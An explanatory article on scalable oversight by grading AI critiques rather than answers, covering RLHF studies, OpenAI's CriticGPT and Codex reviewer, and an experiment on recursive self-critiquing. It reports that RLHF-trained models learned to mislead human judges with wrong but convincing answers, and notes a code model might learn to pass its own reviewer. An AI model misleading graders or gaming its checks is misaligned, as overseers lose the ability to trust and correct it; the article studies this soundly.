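# Grading an AI's critiques instead of its answers

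## Why a critique might be easier to judge than an answer

Critique grading is a method of supervising AI systems. One model produces an answer, and a critic (usually a second model, sometimes a person) writes a critique that names specific flaws in the answer and gives reasons. A grader then grades the critique rather than the answer. This grading is called meta-evaluation, and it is one approach to scalable oversight, which the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) defines as the problem of how people can reliably supervise a model more capable than themselves. Journal editors have long done something similar when they judge whether a referee's report is good, even when they could not redo the research it reviews.

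### The supervisor's problem

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's outputs. The developers then fit a reward model that predicts those ratings, and adjust the language model until its outputs earn high predicted ratings. If the raters cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one that looks right, training rewards the model for producing answers that look right, whether or not they are.

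Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models of about 7 billion parameters either to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, and had people judge the outputs from before and after RLHF. The judges had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in two versions of the question task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The judges put at least as much effort into checking the RLHF-trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were more tangled, and the wrong ones tended to pass the few tests that a person would think of.

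The models are old and the time limits were tight, so the percentages probably don't apply to current systems. The cause is still fairly clear, because when the same team trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, those models misled people far less often.

Raters can also make the opposite error. They may mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out, and training then discourages answers they don't understand. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human at the end of the chain as fast becoming the weak link. Replacing the human with an AI judge doesn't obviously help. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), when verifying an answer is harder than finding a plausible one, a larger judge or a more varied panel of judges does not restore trustworthy supervision.

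### The argument from easy checking

So perhaps the supervisor should judge something else. The case for judging critiques runs like this:

1. Checking a piece of work is easier than producing it.
2. A critique is itself a piece of work that somebody has to produce.
3. So checking a critique should be easier than writing one.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) set out to test the hypothesis that judging a critique of an answer is easier than judging the answer itself. Their example is a long mathematical proof, which is hard to review directly. Someone assessing a review of the proof already knows which steps to look at.

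Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks people want solved, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They compare this with an asymmetry in computer science: finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They note that a bare "yes" or "no" can be as hard to check as to produce, and that checking is easier only when the answer comes with an explanation. Similarly, a critique gives the grader something to check when it identifies a specific error, such as "Step 14 divides by zero when n = 1", rather than just declaring the proof wrong.

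Leike and colleagues built a training scheme called recursive reward modelling on the assumption. A user first trains an assistant on a task simple enough to judge unaided. The assistant then helps the user judge the outputs of a more capable model, that model helps with the next one, and so on. For instance, a user who wanted to train a model to write research papers would first train one to review them. The scheme scales only if each assisting task is simpler and narrower than the task it assists with. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the first of OpenAI's experiments with AI critics, that the assistance must therefore be simpler for the supervisor to judge than the main task. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) still lists recursive reward modelling among the proposed approaches to scalable oversight.

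Grading an answer directly can be written as ∃x φ(x), meaning "there is an answer x that passes the check φ". The model supplies x and a person runs the check. Adding a critic changes the formula to ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where, following Saunders and colleagues, y is a possible critique and φ(x, y) means "y does not expose a real flaw in x". A good answer is then one in which no possible critique exposes a real flaw. No person could survey every possible critique, so the scheme is attractive because the critic searches for the most damaging one and the person checks only that one. This works only if the critic presents a damaging critique whenever one exists.

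### Easier than what?

The argument's premises don't show that grading a critique is easier than judging the answer, which is what the supervisor wants to know. Its conclusion compares grading a critique with writing one, and the supervisor was never going to write one.

Suppose an expert needs 20 minutes to decide whether a proof is sound, 40 minutes to write a critique of exactly what is wrong with it, and 30 minutes to decide whether someone else's critique is right. This fits the argument that checking a critique is easier than writing one, but the supervisor still spends ten minutes more than they would judging the proof directly.

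These numbers are invented, but their order is plausible, because explaining a flaw can be harder than sensing one. Saunders and colleagues note that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but may struggle to explain why a particular photograph of a cat does not show a dog. They also concede that some tasks may have no assisting task that is simpler to judge. For example, a question about how to solve climate change may raise hard economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the climate.

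Whether a critique is easier to judge than an answer is an empirical question, and there is some evidence against assuming that it is. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), experts judged computer programs and, separately, arguments about whether such programs were correct. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops with both false alarms and misses, was 0.984 on the programs and 0.890 on the arguments. About half of the programs were correct, but only a third of the arguments were. That difference shouldn't account for much of the gap, because if the experts had erred at the same rate on both sets, it would have lowered their F1 by only about 0.01.

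The results are more worrying on a harder subset of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. When asked what was wrong with such an argument, experts matched the reference explanation only 26.4% of the time, and the best AI model matched it 40.1% of the time. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity may explain part of this, because the experts often disagreed with one another. Still, a grader ought to catch a critic that correctly calls an answer wrong but misdiagnoses the error.

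### Named flaws and missing flaws

The better reason for optimism is that a critique can reduce how much of the answer the grader has to examine. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts certifying that a 50-page proof is valid throughout with checking whether one step follows from the one before it. A grader may be unable to do the first but can often do the second. The paper calls the evidence for an alleged error a witness (a counterexample, a failing test, a contradiction between two lines) and requires that a grader can check it against a short excerpt of the answer.

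Marro and colleagues had eight language models set each other mathematics problems and attack each other's solutions. When weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced people as the final judges of the alleged errors, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.98 or higher. This is good evidence that a weak grader can settle local disputes in mathematics, but weaker evidence that any single verdict is right, because a ranking can stay the same despite a fair number of wrong verdicts. Marro and colleagues also limit their claim to fields where errors come with short, checkable proofs, and much policy analysis and history won't qualify. Even a well-defined flaw can be hard to check locally. If a critic alleges that a report never mentions its control group, the grader has to search the whole report.

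A confirmed flaw proves the answer wrong, but an answer with no confirmed flaws may still be wrong, because the critic may have missed something. The supervisor can check a flaw the critic names by looking at only part of the answer. Finding one the critic missed requires examining the whole answer, which is the work the supervisor was trying to avoid.

A critique can be measured by its validity and its coverage. *Validity* is the share of the flaws it names that are real (precision), and *coverage* is the share of the real flaws that it names (recall). Suppose an answer has ten flaws. Critic A names three, all real, so its validity is 100% and its coverage is 30%. Critic B names eight, of which six are real, so its validity is 75% and its coverage is 60%. A third critic names nothing, so its coverage is zero and its validity is undefined.

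| Critic | Flaws named | Real flaws among them | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| B | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |

A grader who checks only the named flaws finds no mistakes in A's critique and two in B's, and so prefers A, even though B found twice as many real problems. Finding three more real flaws is probably worth two false alarms when reviewing a bridge design, but perhaps not a blog post. This grader can't weigh that tradeoff, because nothing in A's critique shows that it missed seven flaws. If such grades are used to train the critic, it learns to name only the flaws it is surest of.

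At the extreme, this produces a critic that says nothing and so is never wrong. Its validity is zero divided by zero, so the score has to be set by convention. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) sets precision to 0 when a critique names nothing. That removes the reward for silence, but it also gives a critic that correctly finds nothing wrong with a flawless answer the same zero as one that invents a flaw.

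In 2018, Leike and colleagues warned of the general danger that if an evaluation neglects one aspect of a task, the next model may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. Collecting several critiques of the same answer partly remedies this. If critique B identifies six real flaws, including the three that critique A identifies, a grader who has checked both knows that A's coverage is at most 50% without having read the rest of the answer. The grader still doesn't know that the true figure is 30%.

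These percentages also depend on what counts as one flaw. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of peer reviews, counts one claim for each distinct problem that a paper's authors would answer with one fix or one reply. Without a rule like this, a critic could raise its count by splitting one complaint into four.

### When graders agree

Reliability is how consistently two graders, or one grader on two occasions, give the same critique the same mark. Raw agreement overstates reliability because graders sometimes agree by chance. Two graders who each approve 90% of critiques at random will agree 82% of the time. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. For numerical marks, researchers often use the intraclass correlation,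 which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between critiques rather than differences between graders. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance.

Saunders and colleagues report that labellers in the OpenAI experiment agreed around 75% of the time, both when they compared critiques and when they compared answers. If critiques were easier to judge, one might expect more agreement about them than about answers.

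High agreement between graders wouldn't show that they are right either. Two graders who both check only the named flaws will agree perfectly that A beats B. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that learn from their own consensus, which can reinforce a wrong answer that was most common at the start.

### Three ways to grade a critique

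The most direct way to judge a critique is to read it and check it against the answer. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, has a model check each alleged flaw against the paper and label each real one critical (weight 2) or minor (weight 1). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) rates a critique's correctness and strength separately, because a critique can contain false statements and still refute the position it attacks. DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese mathematical model, had a meta-verifier, which is a model that grades another model's analysis of a proof. This method doesn't require an answer key. It measures whether the criticisms are valid, but provides little information about how many flaws the critique missed unless the grader also goes through the whole answer.

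Another way is to measure a critique's coverage by comparing it with known flaws, either planted or listed by an expert. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits a critique into single statements and calculates the share that are factual. It also calculates recall, the share of points in a reference critique that the new critique contains, and combines the two shares into their harmonic mean, F1. In the ten-flaw example, F1 is 0.46 for A and 0.67 for B, which reverses their order. But the result depends on the quality of the list. GPT-4 wrote the paper's reference critiques, and finding a real flaw that is missing from the reference doesn't raise a critique's recall. Planted flaws avoid this problem, though they may not resemble the mistakes a capable model makes on its own.

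The last way to judge a critique is to give it to whoever wrote the answer and see whether the revision is better. Sun and colleagues found that critiques with higher scores on their measure led to better revisions. But a more precise reviewer can have less effect. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compares two arrangements in which models review each other's attempts at hard mathematics problems. In one test, the reviewer with the higher precision (0.881 against 0.722) had far less effect because the solver used only 9.2% of its useful critiques, against 74.2% in the other arrangement. A grade based on revisions therefore depends on both the quality of the critique and how readily the solver uses it. It also requires somebody to judge whether the revised answer is better, which for a hard enough question is the supervisor's original problem.

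## OpenAI's critics for summaries and code

OpenAI made two early, large attempts to train critics on people's judgements of critiques, one on summaries in 2022 and one on computer code in 2024. Both produced critics that helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The second also showed that people judge critiques more consistently when they already know of a flaw to look for, but the method is meant to supervise answers whose flaws nobody knows.

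### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues chose the task of reading a passage and summarising what it says on a given topic, which takes people ten minutes at most. One passage was a story about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary of its setting placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game.

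The team had labellers grade 8 to 16 model-written critiques of one summary at a time. Labellers marked a critique as helpful if it identified a legitimate shortcoming. For some critiques they also marked how severe the shortcoming was (minor, medium, major or critical, each roughly twice as bad as the last) and whether it concerned missing information, an inaccuracy or poor writing. Labellers who found no helpful critique had to say whether one could exist, so the data gave some information about coverage as well as validity.

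The team then used imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning to train one model to write both summaries and critiques. The model also learned to predict whether labellers would find any flaw in a summary and whether they would call a critique helpful.

In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight model critiques on screen. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. For model-written summaries, the share in which labellers found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor.

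Some of them might also have been false, because a person shown eight plausible complaints may adopt a few wrong ones. To check, the team had labellers write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a severe, hard-to-spot flaw, and record the flaw. Other labellers found the recorded flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic's help. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged the critiques, and considered 73% of the unassisted ones and 71% of the assisted ones valid, so validity barely fell. Assisted labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws, even though the summarized passages were no longer than about 3,000 words.

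Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee better judgement, either. In an earlier experiment, labellers chose the better of two answers, and the team compared their choices with the collective verdict of five unassisted labellers. Human critiques improved the choices, but the improvement from model critiques was too small to distinguish from noise, and the team dropped the experiment.

### Detecting a flaw without stating it

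A critic is of limited use if the model can tell that an answer is bad but can't say why. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by choosing between two of a model's summaries of the same passage in two ways:

- *By detection.* The model predicts how likely labellers are to find a flaw in each summary, and the less suspect summary wins.
- *By critique.* The model writes a critique of each summary, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the summary with the milder flaw wins.

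Labellers then rated the winning summaries. If detection picks better summaries than critique does, the model is responding to something that isn't stated in its critiques.

Detection did pick better summaries. The gap stayed about the same across five increasingly capable models, even though the more capable ones wrote more helpful critiques. Saunders and colleagues conclude that large models may still have relevant knowledge that they don't articulate. They also mention a less worrying possibility, which is that a detector can do well by recognising the style of a labeller who tends to write poor summaries. In that case the model has no particular flaw to report.

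On artificial tasks with a known right answer, detection did better on logic puzzles, and critique did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. The critique method had an advantage in these tests because a perfect checker threw out every false critique, while nothing corrected the detector's mistakes.

Another test comes close to comparing grading answers with grading critiques. The largest model had to tell honest summaries from the deliberately misleading ones. It either scored each summary directly for flaws or wrote several critiques of each summary and used the helpfulness score of the best one. Direct scoring worked better. Writing more critiques helped, but the results seemed to level off below those of direct scoring.

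This is weak evidence against grading critiques. Saunders and colleagues point out that the helpfulness score may have favoured quibbles over severe flaws. People could also judge these summaries directly, so there was little reason to grade critiques of them.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that quoted parts of an answer and attached a comment to each quotation. The procedure had five steps:

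1. Contractors took Python code that ChatGPT had written and planted a subtle bug in it. In one example, the original code `[[] for _ in range(n)]` makes n separate lists. The altered code `[[]] * n` makes n references to a single list, so editing one edits them all. The contractor described the bug as a code reviewer would and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts.
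2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code: three from models, plus the contractor's own description of the bug. On scales from 1 to 7, the contractor scored whether each critique named the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained an invented problem, how concise it was and how good it was overall.
3. The team fitted a reward model to predict the overall scores.
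4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to earn higher predicted scores.
5. When the trained critic reviewed an answer, a search produced 28 candidate critiques and picked one.

Step 2 has separate scores for validity and coverage. But the training signal came from the overall score, so the reward depended partly on how each contractor weighed the two.

The search in step 5 makes that tradeoff adjustable. It repeatedly forces the critic to quote another part of the code and comment on it, keeps the most promising drafts, and then picks the critique with the highest value of r + λh, where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages with comments, and λ is the bonus for each one.

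Suppose a critique with two comments has r = 1.0 and a critique with five comments has r = 0.7. With λ = 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the short critique scores higher. With λ = 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so the long critique scores higher. A higher λ therefore catches more bugs but also lets through more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data, because they would have had to repeat the whole RLHF process for each one.

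### What CriticGPT caught and invented

The team tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural errors, which ChatGPT had made and a labeller had already caught. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On the natural errors, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 62.8% of comparisons, and to one from ordinary ChatGPT in 62.7%. On the planted bugs, they preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

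The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' shorter lists of comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs.

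CriticGPT also invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did, and ordinary ChatGPT did so more often still. The paper charts these rates without printing the figures. Contractors working with CriticGPT had rates between those of people alone and CriticGPT alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, and graders preferred their critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60.4% of comparisons.

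A "team" here was one contractor who received the critic's comments already filled in and could edit them. Contractors mostly kept or deleted these comments and less often added their own, so they were largely grading a critique. They removed some of the false allegations, but the rate remained higher than for people working alone.

The team also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a labeller had rated flawless. When the critic alleged a problem, reviewers who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second labeller rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and those reviewers had read its argument. Still, the critic found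 hundreds of errors that a human labeller had missed.

Critiques made no significant difference on the hardest test, in which contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a competition programming problem without running the code. The contractors' accuracy dropped sharply as the problems got harder, so critiques had plenty of room to help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that unequal effort was the cause. The model had needed many attempts to find a correct solution to such hard problems, while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug. They used an early critic without the search step, and today's models are far stronger, so the result is weak evidence about what critics can do now. The imbalance could return whenever developers use much more computation on answers than on critiques.

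### Why the known bug mattered

Contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a critique named the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or contained an invented problem. McAleese and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does.

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially on ordinary low-rated code with no description of a known bug. Saunders and colleagues had already found that labellers agreed no more often about critiques than about answers. Agreement on overall preference improved significantly when the code had a planted bug and contractors could read a description of it. Planted bugs tend to be more severe than natural ones, so the description may not account for all of the improvement.

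The disagreement seems to have affected training. Critics trained only on comparisons from unmodified code did far worse on both planted and natural bugs, as graded by GPT-4 in place of humans. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent grades had produced a poor reward model. If they are right, people's judgements of critiques were good enough to train on when the grader already knew of a flaw, but much less useful when the grader did not, which is the situation of a supervisor facing a truly difficult answer.

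Planted bugs offer a way around this, because a critic can train on answers with known flaws and then review answers whose flaws nobody knows. CriticGPT's results on natural errors suggest that what it learned did transfer, but incompletely. Before the search step, the critic had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. This version also made fewer false allegations than ordinary ChatGPT but could miss more real problems, although it did better on both counts than a version of ChatGPT with a comparable amount of training.

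A preferred critique is not necessarily more accurate, and this objection applies to all of the preference figures. People may, for example, believe a confident claim that they can't check. McAleese and colleagues accept the objection, writing that stylistic factors may inflate preference rates and that contractors may struggle to verify obscure claims or to notice important issues that a critique missed. They reply that a planted bug gives the grader a fact to check, so the grader can distinguish a critique that catches the bug from one that only reads well.

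That is a good reply for the counts of planted bugs caught, but a weaker one for the 62.8%, which is an overall preference. Contractors had a description of one known bug in that test too, but they couldn't use it to check the critique's other allegations. CriticGPT also won those comparisons while making more false allegations than people did, so the contractors were rewarding something besides validity. They may have been right to do so if the critiques' greater coverage was worth the extra false alarms, but a preference rate can't show whether it was.

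### Code reviewers in daily use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI later deployed in Codex, its coding agent. While CriticGPT saw a question and a short answer, the Codex reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs. OpenAI found that this access let GPT-5 catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms.

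The reviewer favours validity over coverage, and deliberately so. Developers stop using a tool that bothers them with false alarms, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for comments that developers trust. They want comments for which this quantity is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes later, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves an average of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes, so the reviewer should post it. At 25%, the average saving is 15 − 10 − 15 = −10 minutes, so the reviewer should not post it.

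Checking can take much longer than ten minutes. In a 2025 talk of the same title, Trębacz said that even the very experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate review comments found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Several times, Trębacz had also dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right. If checking takes an hour in the example above, even a comment that is certain to be correct only breaks even.

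OpenAI's public settings follow the same priority. On GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, the reviewer flags only the high-priority issues that OpenAI labels P0 and P1. OpenAI's guide *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* also describes a separate security review and review rules that teams can write themselves.

During training, the priorities are reversed. The automated checks that OpenAI uses to train code-writing models are meant to catch as many potential mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider false alarms acceptable for that purpose. These checks can also use extra information about the task, so they depend less on guesses about what the developer intended. The researchers advise against using one verifier for both purposes, partly because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may start writing overly cautious code.

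By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every one inside the company. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. These grades are more informative than a stranger's preference because they come from people who know the code and have to work with the result. But an author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a comment about a real bug, and the grades don't cover bugs the reviewer missed.

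There is less evidence on coverage. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, and it found a large share of the severe ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. This supports the idea that checking code can take less computation than writing it, at least for the kinds of bugs people already find. They also report that fewer accepted changes have needed bug fixes afterwards, but give no figures.

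Codex's reviewer and its code writer are the same underlying model, so they may miss the same mistakes, or the model may learn to write code that gets past its own checks. Developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code that Codex had written entirely, compared with 53% on human-written code. The reviewer also found fewer of the known issues in Codex's code, and its performance there dropped faster when it had less computation. Trębacz and colleagues judge it similarly effective on both. They may be right, since the kinds of code differ, but the numbers would also fit a model that is somewhat worse at catching its own mistakes. This makes it risky to treat a review without comments as proof that code is safe, which Trębacz said some developers had already begun to do.

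## An experiment on whether judging critiques is easier for people

OpenAI's critics helped people find flaws, but that doesn't show that people find critiques easier to judge than answers. Wen and colleagues, the team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu that proposed recursive self-critiquing in 2025, tested this most directly. They also tested whether each further level of critique is easier than the one below it. They compare this to a company in which managers evaluate their subordinates' assessments instead of going through the details themselves.

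People answered more exam questions correctly at each successive level of critique. But critiquing critiques did only slightly better than taking a vote among ordinary critiques with the same amount of work, and the experiment didn't measure how well participants judged a critique.

### The chain of answers and critiques

The team recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full time labelling data. They gave them 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five Chinese exam tasks:

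- English reading from CET-6, a university test that few of the participants had passed
- Chinese reading from the Gaokao, the university entrance exam, which they had all taken
- Mathematics at the same level, leaving out the hardest questions
- Logic, language and arithmetic from the civil service exam
- Visual puzzles from the civil service exam

Participants worked at different levels of a chain:

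1. *Answer.* A participant answers the question and explains why.
2. *Critique.* Another participant reads two such answers, assesses them, and then answers the question.
3. *Critique of critiques.* Another participant reads the two answers and two critiques of them, assesses the critiques, and then answers the question.
4. *Third-level critique.* Another participant also reads two critiques of critiques before answering. The team ran this level only for English and mathematics.

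The team assigned people to levels at random and banned outside references. Participants had a limit of 20 minutes per question but could spread their time flexibly within a batch.

In this experiment, a first-level critique is a direct judgement of two answers, with reasons. Comparing it with a critique of critiques therefore comes close to comparing a supervisor who judges answers with one who judges critiques. The argument from easy checking leaves out this comparison.

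### Higher scores in less time

In mathematics, 66.29% of answers were correct at the first step, 82.50% after a critique and 90.62% after a critique of critiques. Accuracy also rose after each of these two levels of critique in the other four tasks. It rose again in the two tasks with a third-level critique, from 60.94% to 67.19% in English and from 90.62% to 93.75% in mathematics.

Participants also tended to work faster at higher levels, even though they had more to read. Averaged over the five tasks, an answer took 16.8 minutes, a critique 15.4 and a critique of critiques 13.8. The drop was largest in Chinese reading, from 17.8 minutes to 10.3. Mathematics was the exception, where the time rose from 14.6 minutes to 15.5. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.6 for answers to 3.9 for critiques and 4.0 for critiques of critiques.

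These times cover only the last person in the chain. In Chinese reading, a critique of critiques took its author about 10 minutes, but the two answers and two critiques below it had taken other people 63 minutes. The supervisor saves time if AI models write everything below the last level, but if people write it, the whole chain takes far more time than one direct judgement.

### Comparison with voting

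More work usually produces better answers, so Wen and colleagues compared each level with a vote that used the same amount of work. They counted every answer and every critique as one unit. A critique of critiques uses five units: two answers, two critiques and the final judgement. A vote with five units could use five independent answers, or two answers and three critiques of them. In either case the most common choice wins, with ties broken at random.

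| Task | One answer | One critique | Vote among five answers | Vote among three critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.11% | 58.13% | 55.80% | 60.78% | 60.94% |
| Mathematics | 66.29% | 82.50% | 81.81% | 86.61% | 90.62% |
| Chinese reading | 71.56% | 78.65% | 79.69% | 84.38% | 84.38% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.00% | 75.00% | 78.12% | 77.08% | 79.69% |
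| Civil service | 69.69% | 84.38% | 83.59% | 84.90% | 85.94% |
| Average | 64.33% | 75.73% | 75.80% | 78.75% | 80.31% |

The critique of critiques beat the vote among answers in all five tasks, by 4.5 points on average. This is reasonable evidence that having people assess answers is better than just collecting more of them.

But the advantage nearly disappears in the comparison that matters to the supervisor, between judging answers and judging critiques. The critique of critiques beat the vote among critiques by 0.16 points in English and 1.04 in the civil service task, and tied with it in Chinese reading. The gap reached 4 points only in mathematics. The average gap was 1.56 points, equivalent to one question out of 64.

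That gap could easily be due to chance. A score on 64 questions has a standard error of about 4 to 6 points at these levels of accuracy. Comparing two methods on the same questions is less noisy, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. But even if one method was right and the other wrong on only a tenth of the questions, the standard error of the average gap over all 320 questions would be about 1.8 points, which is larger than the gap.

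The third level has a similar problem. At seven units of work, it beat the best vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics, a combined difference of about four questions out of 128.

There is a case for ignoring the votes, though I don't think it fully removes the doubts about the result. Comparing a critique of critiques with the votes counts all the work below it as part of its effort, and AI models could do that work cheaply. If only the supervisor's own time matters, we should compare one critique with one critique of critiques. The critique of critiques was 4.6 points more accurate and took 1.6 minutes less.

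An AI that can easily write two critiques can also write twenty, and a vote among them takes none of the supervisor's time. The vote would fail if all the critiques contained the same mistake, and a human judgement would then be worth the supervisor's time.

### What the participants added

The other baseline, *naive voting*, adds up all the answers people have given so far in the chain, with equal weight. The critique of critiques beat it by 3 to 9 points, and Wen and colleagues conclude that higher-level critics add new insight and don't merely follow the consensus.

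However, naive voting is easy to beat. At the first level, it is a vote between two answers, which on average does no better than picking one at random. At the second level, it gives the original answers as much weight as the more accurate critiques. It scored lower than a single critique in all five tasks.

A better baseline is a participant who copies one of the two critics at random. In the civil service task, this person would score 84.38%. The real participants scored 85.94%, which is one more question right. In mathematics, they got about five more questions right than the copier would.

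The same calculation works one level down, where the lazy participant copies one of the two answers. Participants who judged answers beat this copier by an average of 11.4 points, while those who judged critiques beat theirs by 4.6. Participants judging critiques had fewer mistakes left to fix, but they also fixed a smaller share of them, 19% compared with 32% for those judging answers. The remaining mistakes may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that critiques are harder to judge, but it suggests that the high scores for judging critiques depended a lot on the quality of what participants were reading.

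### Right answers and sound critiques

Wen and colleagues scored participants on the exam question, not on their assessment of the critiques. An example in their instructions shows the difference. A reading question asks which option does not reflect the value of passing on traditional crafts. One answer picks A. The other picks B because the passage mentions pottery for the kitchen, while option B mentions pottery for medicine. Two critics side with B. The model critique of critiques agrees but adds that one critic's argument against the first answer is weak, since "handicraft marks" need not refer to traditional crafts.

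That last remark is meta-evaluation, and it did not affect the score. A participant who called the weak argument excellent and picked B would have scored the same, and so would one who ignored both critiques and worked out the answer from the passage.

This may explain why the results look better than those of Recchia and colleagues, whose experts did worse at judging arguments about programs than at judging the programs. Those experts had to decide whether the argument itself was sound, whereas in an exam a bad argument for the right option still helps people answer correctly.

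Critics also had instructions to concentrate on errors that affected the final choice, and reporting minor ones was optional. That makes sense for a multiple-choice question, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about coverage.

Wen and colleagues suggest three reasons why higher levels might be easier: attention moves from details to general principles, the earlier critiques give the reader a structure to work with, and people are better at comparing two things than at rating one. The advantage of comparison could explain why judging critiques was easier than judging answers, but not why judging critiques of critiques was easier still, because participants compared a pair at both of those levels. The experiment didn't measure the shift to general principles. The extra structure is a plausible reason, but a simpler one is that participants saw more worked solutions to the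 same question at each successive level.

One way to separate these would be to give some participants two answers and two critiques, and others four independent answers to the same question. Voting can't replace having people read the four answers, because a reader can notice that the three agreeing explanations share an error, while a vote only counts them.

### People checking an AI's work

The same participants also oversaw two versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 72 billion. The model wrote the answers and all the critiques below the last level, and a person made the final judgement. The questions were harder this time. They were the last two multiple-choice questions from university entrance exams in mathematics, and reading questions from TEM-4, a test for students majoring in English. The model did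 better than the participants on both kinds of question.

| Task and model | Person alone | Model's answers | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person at the third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.75% | 46.09% | 53.12% | 56.25% | 54.69% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.75% | 63.28% | 68.75% | 70.31% | 65.62% |
| English, 7B | 34.38% | 52.34% | 59.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% |
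| English, 72B | 34.38% | 65.62% | 67.19% | 64.06% | 71.88% |

Encouragingly, people improved on the answers of a model that was better than they were. In mathematics with the larger model, people who scored 43.75% alone reached 68.75% when judging its answers, 5.5 points above the model. Their gain over the larger model was much smaller in English, where they rose from 34.38% to 67.19% but would have scored 65.62% by copying its answers.

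The benefit of going up a level was less clear. Accuracy rose in three of the four conditions when people judged critiques instead of answers, then fell in those same three at the third level. In the fourth, it fell and then rose. Most of these changes amount to only a few questions, so the pattern could easily be noise. Combining the four conditions gives a steadier estimate. If each had 64 questions, as the percentages imply, people got 159 of 256 right when judging answers, 165 when judging critiques and 164 at the third level, which is a small gain from the first extra level and none from the next.

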